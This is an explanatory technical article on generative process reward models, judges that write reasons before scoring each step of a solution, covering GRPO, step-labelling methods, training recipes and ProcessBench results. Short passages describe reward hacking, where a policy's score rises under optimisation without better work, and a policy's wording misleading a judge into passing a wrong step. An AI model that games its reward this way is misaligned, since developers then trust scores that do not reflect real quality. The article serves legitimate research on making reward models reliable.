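# Generative process reward models: judges that write reasons before scoring steps, and whether the reasons improve the reward

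## What a process reward model is, and what changes when it explains itself

A process reward model (PRM) is a language model that grades another language model's reasoning one step at a time. Developers use the grades to pick the best of several attempted solutions, or to train the model that writes the solutions. Through 2024 most PRMs returned only a number for each step. Many newer ones first explain what is right or wrong with the step, in a few sentences to a few pages, and then grade it. The explanation might make the grade more accurate. It might also make the grade harder or easier to game, and a good result on accuracy does not settle which.

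In this literature, the policy is the model that writes the solutions. The term comes from reinforcement learning, where it means whatever picks the next action. A judge is any model that grades another model's output, and a judge that grades correctness is also called a verifier. The reward is the number the grading produces.

Take a shirt that costs 40 dollars. The shop takes 25% off and then adds 10% tax. A policy has to work out the final price, and writes four steps:

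1. The discount is 25% of 40, which is 10.
2. The price after the discount is 30.
3. The tax is 10% of 40, which is 4.
4. The total is 34.

The right answer is 33. Tax applies to the reduced price, so step 3 should have taken 10% of 30, which is 3.

An outcome reward depends on the final answer alone. This solution gets 0, which doesn't show which step went wrong. A solution with wrong steps can also get full marks. If step 3 had read "10% of 40, which is 3", two errors would have cancelled and the solution would have ended in the right answer. Solutions with a right answer and a wrong step are common on hard problems. In *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), experts read solutions by open models that ended in the right answer. They found at least one wrong step in 3.5% of the solutions to grade-school problems (GSM8K), 18.8% of those to competition problems (MATH), and 32.2%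 and 51.8% of those to problems from two olympiad-level sets (OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH, respectively).

A process reward scores every step. Steps 1 and 2 get a 1, and step 3 gets a 0. Step 4 is hard to score because its addition is correct, since 30 plus 4 is 34, but it uses a wrong number from earlier. Researchers usually avoid this problem by looking for the first wrong step and ignoring the steps after it.

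### Selecting and training with a reward

The simplest use of a judge is best-of-N, which leaves the policy unchanged. The policy writes N solutions to the same problem, the judge scores them, and the highest-scoring one becomes the answer.

In reinforcement learning, the policy writes solutions, the solutions earn rewards, and a training algorithm adjusts the policy's parameters to make high-reward solutions more likely. In mathematics, a program can often compute the reward by comparing the final answer with a known one. Many other tasks allow no such check, so learned judges score the solutions instead. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes these scores as proxies for the intended objective.

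The algorithm that comes up most often in work on these judges is GRPO, short for Group Relative Policy Optimization, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. For each problem the policy writes a group of G solutions with rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$. Each solution then gets an advantage, which measures how much better it did than its group:

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{d}$$

Here $\bar{r}$ is the mean of the group's rewards and $d$ is their standard deviation.

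Suppose the policy writes four solutions to the shirt problem and only the first reaches 33. The rewards are 1, 0, 0, 0, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.433. The first solution therefore has an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433, or about 1.73, and each of the others has about −0.58. Training makes every token (word or word fragment) of the first solution more likely and every token of the others less likely. If all four solutions earn the same reward, the numerator and denominator are both zero for each solution. Implementations therefore add a small positive constant to the denominator, as in the version of the formula in *OR Else* (2026), so every advantage is zero and the group contributes nothing to training.

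With an outcome reward, the −0.58 applies to the whole faulty shirt solution, including its two correct opening steps. *DeepSeekMath* also describes a version for process rewards. It normalises all the step rewards in the group by their common mean and standard deviation, then gives each token the sum of the normalised rewards from its own step onward. The penalty for step 3 therefore no longer affects step 4, but it still affects steps 1 and 2, so locating an error does not confine the penalty to the step that contains it.

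### Three forms of judge

*GenPRM* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses a common notation to describe three ways of building a PRM. Let $s_t$ be the problem and the steps before step $t$, $a_t$ be step $t$, and $r_t$ be its label, 1 for correct and 0 for incorrect. The judge is $r_\psi$, with parameters $\psi$.

A classifier PRM maps the text straight to a score between 0 and 1. Papers also call it scalar or discriminative. Typically its builders take a language model, swap the final layer that predicts words for one that outputs a score, and train the result to minimise the cross-entropy loss:

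$$\mathcal{L}_{CE}(\psi) = -\mathbb{E}\left[\, r_t \log r_\psi(s_t, a_t) + (1 - r_t)\log\big(1 - r_\psi(s_t, a_t)\big) \right]$$

For step 3 of the shirt solution, the label is 0, so only the second term of the loss remains. A score of 0.62 gives a loss of −log 0.38, about 0.97, while a score of 0.10 gives a loss of about 0.11. Training therefore lowers the score for such steps.

A direct generative PRM keeps the layer that predicts words and learns to answer "Yes" or "No" to the question of whether the step is correct. The reward is the probability it assigns to "Yes":

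$$\hat{r}_t = r_\psi(\text{Yes} \mid s_t, a_t)$$

A generative PRM writes a rationale $v_t$ before the verdict, and the probability of "Yes" now depends on that rationale and on the ones it wrote for earlier steps (all of them together are $v_{1:t}$):

$$v_t \sim r_\psi(\cdot \mid v_{1:t-1}, s_t, a_t), \qquad \hat{r}_t = r_\psi(\text{Yes} \mid v_{1:t}, s_t, a_t)$$

With made-up numbers, the outputs for step 3 could look like this:

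| Judge | Output for step 3 | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier PRM | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Direct generative PRM | No | 0.41, the probability of "Yes" |
| Generative PRM, first sample | Tax applies to the price after the discount. That price is 30, and 10% of 30 is 3, so 4 is wrong. No. | 0.04 |
| Generative PRM, second sample | 10% of 40 is 4, so the arithmetic is right. Yes. | 0.95 |

The last two rows come from the same judge. The symbol $\sim$ in the formula means that the judge samples its rationale at random, so a second run can produce different reasons and a different reward. Zhao and colleagues deal with this by averaging the reward over several rationales. The formula also shows that earlier rationales stay in the input, so a bad argument about step 1 can affect the verdict on step 3.

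Papers use the word "generative" loosely. Some classifiers score each step by printing "+" or "−", which is technically generating text. *StepWiser* (Xiong, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) still counts these models as discriminative because they output no justification. That distinction seems more useful, so "generative PRM" without a qualifier here means a judge that writes its reasons before scoring.

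### From step labels to written critiques

*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022), from DeepMind, was the first broad comparison of step-level and outcome-level supervision. It used the grade-school problems of GSM8K. A policy that learned only from whether its final answers were right got 23.5% of them wrong, and one that learned to imitate human-written solutions did about as well, with 22.3% wrong. But among problems with a right final answer, human raters found a faulty step in 19.8% of the first policy's solutions and 11.4% of the second's. Those rates are noisy. They range from 7.9% to 31.7% for the first policy and from 4.8% to 18.0% for the second, depending on whether both raters had to agree or one was enough.

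The same researchers trained reward models on final-answer labels and on step labels. Unexpectedly, the predictions of a model trained only on final-answer labels matched the step labels more closely than the labels it was trained on. The researchers warned that this might be peculiar to the dataset. Their reward models judged each step by predicting the word "correct" or "incorrect" after it, so the direct generative form is as old as the comparison between the two kinds of label.

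OpenAI took up the question six months later with harder problems and many more labels. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) collected 800,000 human judgements of single steps in solutions to MATH problems. They published these as PRM800K, a dataset that much later work relies on. They tested their reward models by best-of-N selection, and the solutions the PRM chose were correct for 78.2% of a representative set of MATH problems. On recent science and mathematics exams, with 100 sampled solutions per question, the PRM reached 72.9%, against 63.8% for an outcome-trained reward model and 61.3% for a simple majority vote over final answers. The two large reward models had learned from different data, which makes the comparison less clear, but step supervision also did better in a smaller experiment on identical data. Lightman and colleagues deliberately did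 no reinforcement learning on the policy, so their result is about choosing among solutions and leaves open what happens when a policy trains against such a judge.

The idea of writing a critique before scoring took hold in 2024 for judges that score whole answers. *Critique-out-Loud Reward Models* (Ankner, Paul and colleagues, August 2024) describes a judge that writes a critique of an answer and then predicts a numerical reward from it. Accuracy on RewardBench, which tests whether a judge prefers the better of two answers, rose by 4.65 percentage points for a model with 8 billion parameters and by 5.84 points for one with 70 billion.

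*Generative Verifiers* (Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues, 2024), published in the same month, compared all three forms on whole solutions. One of its examples has become a standard illustration of what a rationale can do. Two streaming services cost 10 dollars each, with 20% off for buying both, and a policy's solution overlooks the word "each" and prices the pair at 8 dollars. The classifier gave this wrong solution a score of 0.999. The judge that wrote rationales worked out that the pair should cost 16 dollars and gave the solution an average score of 0.0015 over many rationales. The result was less decisive in a second example, a harder algebra problem, where the classifier gave a wrong solution 0.827 and the judge that wrote rationales only narrowly rejected it, with a score of 0.438.

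Later that year, Mahan, Phung and colleagues (2024) found a narrower benefit from reasoning in *Generative Reward Models*. They asked a small Llama model, with no extra training, to choose the better of two answers. Letting it reason first raised its accuracy on one preference dataset from 52.25% to 67.75%. After training, reasoning made little difference on data like the training data, where the best judge with reasoning scored 73.9% and judges without it scored about 73% to 74%. The large advantage over conventional reward models appeared on unfamiliar data.

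The step-level versions followed in 2025. Zhao and colleagues built a judge that writes and runs code as part of its check. In *Process Reward Models That Think*, Khalifa, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned reasoning models on a thousand synthetic verifications. Xiong and colleagues trained their judge with reinforcement learning.

### What a rationale might buy, and what it might cost

One attraction of a judge that writes reasons is that it can use more computation to score a step. A classifier scores each step in a single pass through the network, whether the step is trivial or subtle, so any reasoning it does has to fit inside that pass. A judge that writes can work through the arithmetic before scoring the step, and its operator can add more computation by asking for longer rationales or for several of them.

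Rationales may also reduce the need for labels, the expensive part of building a PRM. Khalifa and colleagues trained a judge on about 8,000 step labels, roughly 1% of PRM800K, and it beat a classifier trained from the same base model on 712,000 labels. But *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that recent generative PRMs still get their supervision from human step labels or stronger judges.

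A written rationale also gives a developer something to read and dispute, unlike a bare score of 0.62. Khalifa and colleagues print a sample output that gives a fair idea of what to expect, for a problem about cutting a small cube from the corner of a block. The judge correctly passes every step. Near the end, its text includes the possibility that a cut can change the surface area, followed only by "in this case, it seems to hold up," with no supporting argument.

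A judge that writes more text has more chances to make an error before it gives its verdict. In the second sample in the table above, the judge checked the multiplication, overlooked the tax base and passed a wrong step with high confidence. A rationale is sound if its stated reasons are true, and faithful if the verdict depends on it. A rationale can have either property without the other, and a correct verdict guarantees neither, since a judge that guesses between "Yes" and "No" will be right about half the time. The policy also writes the text that the judge reads, so its wording can mislead the judge. If step 3 had said "sales tax applies to the list price, so the tax is 10% of 40", a judge might well have repeated the false premise in its rationale and passed the step. A classifier can fall for such wording too, and only experiments can show whether writing a rationale makes a judge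 more or less likely to catch it.

### Accuracy on a test set, and reliability under pressure

The usual test of a PRM's accuracy is ProcessBench, which a team at Alibaba released in December 2024. It contains 3,400 solutions by twelve open models to problems from the four sets named earlier. For each solution, the judge must return the position of the first wrong step, counting from 0, or −1 if there is none. The right response to the shirt solution is 2. A judge that returns scores needs a cut-off for deciding that a step is wrong. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026), for example, takes the first step that scores below 0.5.

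The headline number is an F1 score. It differs from the textbook F1, which combines precision and recall. Here it is the harmonic mean of two accuracies, one on solutions that contain an error (where the judge must find the exact step) and one on solutions that contain none:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \cdot \text{acc}_{\text{error}} \cdot \text{acc}_{\text{correct}}}{\text{acc}_{\text{error}} + \text{acc}_{\text{correct}}}$$

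A judge that accepts every solution scores 100% on correct solutions and 0% on flawed ones, which gives it an F1 of 0. A judge that scores 90% on correct solutions and 60% on flawed ones has an F1 of 72. Papers usually average F1 over the four problem sets, but some report only the two hardest, so the two figures are not comparable.

The launch results show why it is hard to isolate the effect of writing reasons. Zheng and colleagues prompted general language models to critique each solution before naming the faulty step. The best open one, QwQ-32B-Preview, scored 71.5, and OpenAI's o1-mini scored 87.9. The best classifier PRM then publicly available scored 42.1, but the models also differed in size and training. In a cleaner comparison from the same table, the classifier scored higher. Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct scored 19.9 when prompted to write critiques without being trained to, and 56.5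 after the team turned it into a classifier and trained it on PRM800K.

The ProcessBench team discarded about 30% of the solutions because fewer than three experts agreed on the label. That probably removed some of the hardest cases, and the team acknowledges that some labels for difficult problems may still be wrong. The benchmark also scores only the position of the error, so a judge that picks the right step for a nonsensical reason gets full credit.

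The larger limitation is that a test set is fixed, whereas a judge in use faces solutions that its own scores have helped to select. Suppose that one wrong solution in a hundred has some feature that earns it a top score. On a test set, this lowers the judge's accuracy on wrong solutions by one percentage point. Among a hundred independently sampled wrong solutions, the chance that at least one has the feature is $1 - 0.99^{100}$, about 63%, and best-of-N favors that solution because it selects for the highest score. Reinforcement learning goes further, because it can make the feature more common with each update. Pan, Liang and Lin (2026) describe the underlying difficulty in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*. As the policy changes, it produces text increasingly unlike the judge's training data, and the judge has to extrapolate. When the score rises but the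 work does not improve, researchers call it reward hacking. PRMs are open to it because, as *VeriGate* (2026) notes, they learn from imperfect labels and a policy can exploit the resulting flaws.

A judge can be accurate on a fixed set and still be unreliable under optimisation, and there is some evidence that rationales can improve accuracy without improving reliability. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) studied creative writing, using judges that compared whole stories. Judges that reasoned first were more accurate on a fixed test at every size, but judges that answered directly trained the better policy in seven of eight matched settings, as rated by a larger learned judge.

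## Labelling which steps are correct

Training a judge requires splitting solutions into steps and labelling which steps are correct. Some labels record whether a step is true, and others record whether it helps solve the problem. This difference matters more for a judge that must explain its verdicts than for one that only returns a number.

### Where one step ends

The simplest way to divide a solution into steps is to split it at line breaks. Lightman and colleagues made this workable by training their generator to write one step per line. Ordinary model output follows this format less consistently. Zhao and colleagues worried that splitting at line breaks ignores meaning and makes the steps too small, so they began every solution with "Step 1:" and let the model number the rest.

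Xiong and colleagues consider both methods too crude. Models tend to put a blank line before and after each equation, so one "step" may announce that an equation is coming and the next may hold the equation alone. The first gives a judge nothing to check, and the second arrives without its explanation. They wrote three rules instead:

- A chunk has a single purpose, such as setting up an equation or finishing one calculation.
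- Its lines form an unbroken line of reasoning.
- A new chunk starts when the work enters a new phase, for example when solving gives way to checking the answer.

A large Llama model applied these rules to correct solutions, and the team fine-tuned the policy on the results so that it marks its own chunks as it writes. For a 7-billion-parameter policy, this cut the average number of steps from 9.9 to 6.8 without changing accuracy on MATH problems. Having fewer steps makes labelling cheaper, because each step needs a label. Labelling for this policy still took about 14 days on eight A100 GPUs.

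The chunks also helped the judge, though the team tested this only with a 1.5-billion-parameter model. Under one of the labelling rules described below, ProcessBench F1 rose from 31.0 to 36.2 for a judge that wrote reasons and was trained with reinforcement learning. A classifier fine-tuned on the same labels barely improved, from 23.9 to 24.1.

### Asking people

For PRM800K, Lightman and colleagues had labellers mark each step as positive, neutral or negative. A neutral step is correct, reasonable in context and easy to verify. A positive step also moves the solution forward. Any other step is negative. The labels therefore distinguished correctness from progress, but that distinction mostly disappeared in use because the best scoring method counted neutral steps as positive.

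Labellers saw the correct final answer but no reference solution, since one might have biased them towards a particular route. To qualify, they had to agree with the researchers on at least 75% of 30 screening questions, a fairly low bar that suggests the task is hard. For most of the dataset they stopped at the first negative step, so step 4 of the shirt solution would have no label. The team mainly chose solutions that had a wrong answer but a high score from its best PRM at the time. Only 14.2% of the labelled solutions end in a correct answer, though 73.1% of the labelled steps are correct.

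The rubric in *VersaPRM* (2025), a PRM for several subjects, has a similar middle grade for steps that are correct but redundant. It also counts a sensible approach as good even if it leads nowhere, and a step that takes extensive effort to verify as bad even if it is true.

### Letting the final answer decide

Rollouts replace the labeller with a sampling procedure. Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*, defined the quality of a step as its potential to lead to the right answer. To estimate it, a model called the completer starts from the solution as it stands after step $t$ and finishes it $K$ times. If the completions end in answers $y_1, \dots, y_K$ and the right answer is $y^*$, the estimate is

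$$q_t = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{j=1}^{K} \mathbb{1}[\,y_j = y^*\,]$$

where $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 when the two answers match and 0 otherwise. A soft label is $q_t$ itself. A hard label is 1 if any completion succeeds and 0 if none does. The second is often called the absolute rule, because it looks at one success rate without comparing it to anything.

Suppose that 6 of 8 completions of the shirt solution reach 33 when they start after step 2, so $q_2 = 0.75$. Step 3 mistakenly taxes the list price, and only 1 of 8 completions that start after it reaches 33, by recalculating the tax as 3. So $q_3 = 0.125$, and the absolute rule labels step 3 correct because $q_3$ is above zero.

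Wang and colleagues labelled 160 grade-school steps by hand and found that the absolute rule agreed with them on 86% when it used four rollouts. More rollouts estimate the success rate better, but they made the labels less accurate because they raise the chance that at least one completion fixes the error in a wrong step, which the rule then labels correct. If each completion has a one-in-eight chance of fixing the error, at least one succeeds 41% of the time with 4 rollouts, 66% with 8 and 99% with 32.

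*Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) also attributes overestimated steps to completers correcting earlier mistakes, and adds that the labels depend heavily on which model is the completer. *Training Data Efficiency in Multimodal Process Reward Models* (2026) uses a binomial model of the rollouts to show that, among steps labelled correct, those with the fewest successful rollouts have the least reliable labels.

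Requiring a larger share of completions to succeed before labelling a step correct doesn't produce better judges. In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) tried cut-offs from 1/8 to 7/8 with eight completions per step. The judges got worse as the cut-off rose, and the any-success rule worked best. This is likely because completers often fail on hard problems even after a correct step, so a fixed cut-off labels correct steps in those problems as wrong.

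### Comparing a step with the one before

Zhao and colleagues judge each step against its own starting point. Their relative progress estimation divides the success rate after the step by the rate before it:

$$P_t = \frac{q_t}{q_{t-1}}, \qquad \text{label} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } P_t \ge 0.8 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

For step 3 of the shirt solution, $P_3 = 0.125 / 0.75$, or about 0.17, so the rule labels the step incorrect. Once the success rate reaches zero, the method sets the rates of all later steps to zero too. *Enhancing Bug-Exposing Test Generation via Step-Level Credit Assignment* (2026) borrows the idea for writing software tests. If the previous step's rate is zero, the ratio is undefined, and the step instead needs a success rate of at least 0.5 to be labelled correct.

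A ratio of two estimates is noisier than either estimate. If a harmless step leaves the true success rate at 50%, then with eight rollouts before it and eight after, the ratio falls below 0.8 by chance about 31% of the time. With 64 rollouts on each side, this happens about 10% of the time.

Zhao and colleagues vary the number of rollouts with the difficulty of the problem, measured by how often the model solves it from scratch. They use 128 rollouts when the model succeeds less than 10% of the time, 64 when it succeeds between 10% and 90% of the time, and 32 above 90%. Hard problems need the most because successes are rare. If a correct step leads to the answer only 5% of the time, the chance that every rollout fails is 66% with 8 rollouts and 0.1% with 128.

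Xiong and colleagues tested two relative rules against the absolute one. The first is the same ratio, with a threshold of 0.7 for their 7B model and 0.8 for their 1.5B model. The second, which they call effective reward, adds a term for the change in the best-of-4 success rate, meaning the chance that at least one of four attempts succeeds:

$$q_t + \alpha\,(b_t - b_{t-1}) > 0, \qquad b_t = 1 - (1 - q_t)^4$$

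They set $\alpha$ to 0.8 for the 7B model. Step 3 of the shirt solution lowers the best-of-4 rate from 0.996 to 0.414, a drop of 0.582. The left-hand side is therefore 0.125 − 0.8 × 0.582, or about −0.34, so the step is again labelled incorrect.

Xiong and colleagues motivate these rules with a pair of cases that the absolute rule treats alike: a step that raises the success rate from 10% to 50%, and one that lowers it from 60% to 55%. At their chosen settings, though, both relative rules also label both steps correct. The rules part ways only on large drops. Their ProcessBench F1 scores were:

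| Judge | Absolute | Ratio | Effective reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writes reasons, 7B | 53.8 | 60.5 | 61.9 |
| Writes reasons, 1.5B | 36.1 | 36.2 | 34.8 |
| Classifier, 7B | 38.9 | 35.7 | 39.7 |
| Classifier, 1.5B | 27.2 | 24.1 | 29.2 |

The team overstates the advantage of relative labels by calling it consistent across all its results. The gain is large for the 7B judge that writes reasons but absent or negative for the smaller one, and the ratio rule hurt both classifiers. When the judges guided a search for solutions, the relative rules did better at both sizes, but by less than two percentage points for the judges that write reasons.

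The gain was also modest in GenPRM, the judge that Zhao and colleagues built. Its F1 was 73.2 with absolute labels and 75.2 with a ratio threshold of 0.8, though absolute labels did a point better on the OlympiadBench problems. A threshold of 1.0, which rejects any step that lowers the success rate, gave 72.3, worse than absolute labels. This fits the arithmetic above, since chance alone would push the ratio below 1.0 for many harmless steps.

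### True steps and helpful steps

Rollouts measure whether a step makes success likely, whatever threshold is chosen. Zhang and colleagues point out that predicting the outcome is what a value model does, whereas a PRM is supposed to assess whether the current step is correct. Two variants of the shirt solution show how these two assessments can differ.

The first is the version in which step 3 reads "10% of 40, which is 3" and two errors cancel. Nearly every completion will reach 33, so the success rate goes up and all three rules label the false step correct. If step 3 instead reads "10% of the list price is 4", it is true, but it makes the completer more likely to add 4 to the price. If the success rate then falls from 6 in 8 to 2 in 8, both relative rules label the true statement incorrect, while the absolute rule labels it correct.

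A bad label pushes a classifier's score in the wrong direction, but a judge that writes reasons also has to argue for the bad label. Xiong and colleagues prompt the judge to check whether a chunk contains any explicit errors, but reward it for matching the rollout label. This rewards rationales that overlook a false multiplication in the first variant and rationales that find fault with a true sentence in the second. Enough cases like these could teach a judge to guess how the solution will end and then write reasons to fit.

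Zhao and colleagues partly avoid the problem through their definition of a positive step, which should be both correct and beneficial. Their main protection is a second check by QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model, which identifies the first wrong step in each solution and writes the rationales later used for training. If its verdict on any step disagrees with the rollout label, the whole solution is discarded. This consensus filter removed about 51% of the data and left roughly 23,000 training examples. QwQ-32B would presumably mark "10% of 40 is 3" as wrong, in which case that solution would be left out of the judge's training data.

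### How noisy each source is

Zhang and colleagues, who work on Alibaba's Qwen models, compared the three sources of labels by training the same 7B classifier on each. The classifiers in the first two rows below were trained on the same 860,000 solutions, labelled once by rollouts and once by Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct acting as a judge. The third was trained on PRM800K.

| Source of labels | Solutions | F1, GSM8K | F1, Omni-MATH | F1, average | Best-of-8 accuracy |
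|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rollouts | 860,000 | 74.0 | 19.8 | 40.1 | 65.9% |
| Another model | 860,000 | 60.9 | 36.1 | 46.5 | 65.3% |
| People | 264,000 | 68.2 | 44.3 | 56.5 | 64.9% |

The judge trained on rollout labels was the best on grade-school problems but by far the worst on olympiad-level ones. On Omni-MATH, it found the first wrong step in only 12.1% of flawed solutions. It also passed only 54.4% of correct solutions, compared with 95.4% for the judge trained on another model's labels, so leniency alone doesn't explain the errors it missed.

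In the best-of-8 column, the three judges rank in the opposite order, but the differences are small, and all three did worse than a plain majority vote, which scored 66.2%. Best-of-8 also checks only final answers, so a judge isn't penalized for approving a flawed solution that happens to reach the right answer. Wang and colleagues reported that their automatic labels beat PRM800K, but they too measured this by selecting solutions.

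The Qwen team also tried a consensus filter, which kept a solution only if the rollout labels and the model labels agreed on the location of the error. The filter kept about 40% of solutions. A judge trained on these clearly beat one trained on all the rollout labels, and roughly matched one trained on all the model labels. Labels that agree can still be wrong, since both methods can miss the same error. The filter also probably discards many of the hardest solutions, so the judge may see too few of the cases it most needs.

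Audits give a rough idea of how many label errors remain. In *Enhancing Bug-Exposing Test Generation*, reviewers corrected 46 of 450 step labels, or about 10%. *PRO-Step* (2026), which trains a PRM for answering questions with a search engine, took its labels from QwQ-32B, and human reviewers agreed with 84% of them. A second audit used a frontier model instead of human reviewers. Agreement was 0.82 for final answers, 0.52 for searches and 0.12 for intermediate reasoning, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The reasoning steps made up only a tenth of that audit, and they were judged on whether they added something new and useful, which is subjective. Still, a PRM for mathematics mostly has to grade reasoning.

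### Labels from formal tools

A proof checker can label steps without relying on opinion or luck. FoVer, a 2025 method by Kamoi and colleagues, labels the steps of formal reasoning with Z3, a solver for logical constraints, and Isabelle, a proof assistant. *VeriBound* (Rahman and Alsharari, 2026) reports that PRMs trained on these labels also got better at checking ordinary mathematics and questions in plain language. Formal checks can also reward a policy directly, without a learned judge, as in *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (2026).

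*LeanPRM* (Lafuente-Mercado, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) extends the method to proofs written in prose. A Claude model writes a proof in numbered sentences and pairs each sentence with a command in Lean, a language whose proofs a computer can check. The model gets no feedback from Lean, so it can't repair its mistakes before they become training data. Lean then runs the commands in order. Sentences before the first failure count as correct, and the failing sentence and all later ones count as incorrect. This process produced 152,005 labels on 10,634 proofs without human labelling.

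The weakness of this method is that a command can fail on a technicality even when the sentence paired with it is mathematically correct. A second model call reads the error message, tries one repair and classifies any remaining failure as mathematical or formal. The team then had Claude Opus 5 review a sample of proofs without seeing the labels. It disputed 1 of the 52 proofs labelled correct, but found no error in 20 of the 47 labelled incorrect.

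Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues responded by removing every proof whose first failure was formal. In the two largest categories they kept, the reviewer still judged 13 of 30 flagged steps sound. This pipeline's "correct" labels are therefore far more reliable than its "incorrect" ones. Under the absolute rule, by contrast, lucky repairs make the "correct" labels less reliable.

The labels were still useful. The team trained two copies of a 4B judge that reasons before it labels, one on these proofs and one on PRM800K, with the same recipe and number of updates. The Lean-trained copy scored higher on four of five benchmarks, including Hard2Verify, a set of difficult open-ended proofs (72.8 to 63.1). It scored lower on ProcessBench (74.9 to 83.0), barely above the untrained model's 74.3. PRM800K resembles the short solutions in ProcessBench, and Lean and ProcessBench also define errors differently.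 Lean rejects a true step that lacks a justification, while ProcessBench counts the gap as an error only if it makes the solution invalid. Nobody has yet trained a judge on the same proofs with another model's labels, so the gains could come from Lean's verdicts or just from training on proofs.

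## Training a judge to write its reasons first

Step labels give a judge the right verdicts but no reasons to learn from. Developers address this in two main ways. In imitation, a strong model writes many verification texts, a filter keeps those with the right verdicts, and the judge learns to reproduce them. In reinforcement learning, the judge writes its own texts and earns a reward whenever the verdict is right. Several recent methods use imitation first, then reinforcement learning.

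### What goes wrong without training

A reasoning model can grade a solution when prompted, without further training. Khalifa and colleagues tried this on the two hardest problem sets in ProcessBench before building their own judge, ThinkPRM. Small changes to the instruction's wording shifted F1 by up to 3 or 4 points, more than some of the training stages described below add.

Many outputs also contained no readable verdict. Sometimes the model solved the problem from scratch instead of checking the solution it was given. Other times it kept trying new ways to verify the same step, or repeated itself until it ran out of tokens. For one 14-billion-parameter model, the texts that led to accurate verdicts were mostly under 3,000 tokens long, while those that led to inaccurate verdicts clustered at 7,000 to 8,000 tokens.

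One output that the team printed shows how solving a problem can interfere with checking a solution. The problem asks for the value of an infinite continued fraction. The judge correctly identified that step 6 of the solution mishandles a multiplication, which was enough for a verdict. It then computed the value numerically and got about 2.414, where its own algebra had correctly given 1.414. The rest of the output is an attempt to reconcile the two values.

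### Learning from a stronger model's texts

To train ThinkPRM, Khalifa and colleagues took partial solutions from PRM800K and had QwQ-32B-Preview write four verification texts for each. The prompt asked for a short critique and a verdict on every step, stopping at the first error. The team kept sampling until it had 1,000 texts that met four conditions:

- Every step has a verdict in the required format.
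- All the verdicts match the human labels.
- The text is at most 4,096 tokens long.
- About half of the texts concern correct solutions.

The length limit removes texts that loop, and the format rule removes those in which the model started solving the problem instead of judging the steps. The remaining texts contain 8,099 step verdicts and average about 1,000 tokens. The team cut everything after the last verdict so that the judge would also learn when to stop.

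The training itself is ordinary fine-tuning. If a kept text consists of the tokens $y_1, \dots, y_m$, and $x$ is the problem together with the partial solution, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{j=1}^{m} \log r_\psi(y_j \mid x, y_{1:j-1})$$

Training weights every token equally, whether it belongs to the reasons or the verdict. Fine-tuning a 14B judge this way took an hour and a half on a single A100 GPU.

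F1 rose for every model the team trained. The smallest, with 1.5 billion parameters, gained more than 70 points, so it must have started below 30, which is worse than random guessing on either problem set (39.1 and 32.7). Much of its improvement probably came from learning to produce a verdict at all. Unreadable verdicts became rarer for every model except QwQ-32B-Preview, where they became slightly more common. The team suspects this happened because it fine-tuned that model by training only a small set of added parameters.

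### Filtering by step or by outcome

Human step labels are expensive, and filtering on the final answer alone would avoid the need for them. Khalifa and colleagues tested this on a larger scale. Their outcome filter kept a text if its last verdict was "correct" for a right final answer or "incorrect" for a wrong one. This produced 128,000 texts, while the filter on step labels produced 65,000. They trained a 1.5B judge on each set and used it to choose which partial solutions the policy continued in a search on MATH problems. The judge trained on outcome-filtered texts was clearly worse, despite having almost twice as much data.

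The shirt solution from the introduction has a wrong final answer, 34, so the weaker filter, which checks only the outcome, keeps any text in which the judge ends by rejecting a step. The judge could accept the faulty tax calculation in step 3 and then reject the correct addition in step 4, or it could reject the discount in step 1 and stop there. Training on either text would teach the judge to blame the wrong step. The step filter would remove both.

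For a correct solution, the step filter keeps any text that says "correct" at every step, even one that approves each step without checking anything. About half of the 1,000 training texts concern correct solutions, and 92.3% of the step verdicts across all 1,000 are "correct". A text about a flawed solution has to name the right step, which is harder to do by luck, but a blind guess would still succeed one time in ten on a ten-step solution. Khalifa and colleagues acknowledge that spurious texts may remain.

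### Code and preference pairs

Zhao and colleagues added a check that doesn't depend on the model's own arithmetic. In their recipe, GenPRM, the rationale for each step has two parts, an analysis in words and a short program that tests the step. The pipeline runs the program and pastes the output into the text before the judge continues. If $f_t$ is the output for step $t$, the reward becomes

$$\hat{r}_t = r_\psi(\text{Yes} \mid v_{1:t}, f_{1:t}, s_t, a_t)$$

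so the verdict depends on the rationales and also on what the programs returned. When a program's output contradicted the analysis, QwQ-32B, which wrote the training texts, tended to reconsider until the two agreed. Zhao and colleagues then fine-tuned judges with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters on the texts that passed their consensus filter. The finished judge writes programs too, so anyone using it needs somewhere to run them.

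Code helps only if the judge understands the problem well enough to compute the right thing. Step 3 of the shirt solution calculates the tax on 40 instead of 30. A program that multiplies 30 by 0.10 returns 3 and exposes the error, but one that multiplies 40 by 0.10 returns 4, which matches the step and makes a wrong approval look better supported.

In *R-PRM*, She, Liu and colleagues (2025) used far more text and added a second stage of training. They had Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct write four analyses for each example in PRM800K. Each analysis reviews the earlier steps, identifies the current step's purpose and where its data come from, checks that the step is consistent with the earlier ones, verifies the calculation, and ends in "yes" or "no". They then fine-tuned a 7B mathematics model on the roughly 289,000 analyses whose answer matched the human label.

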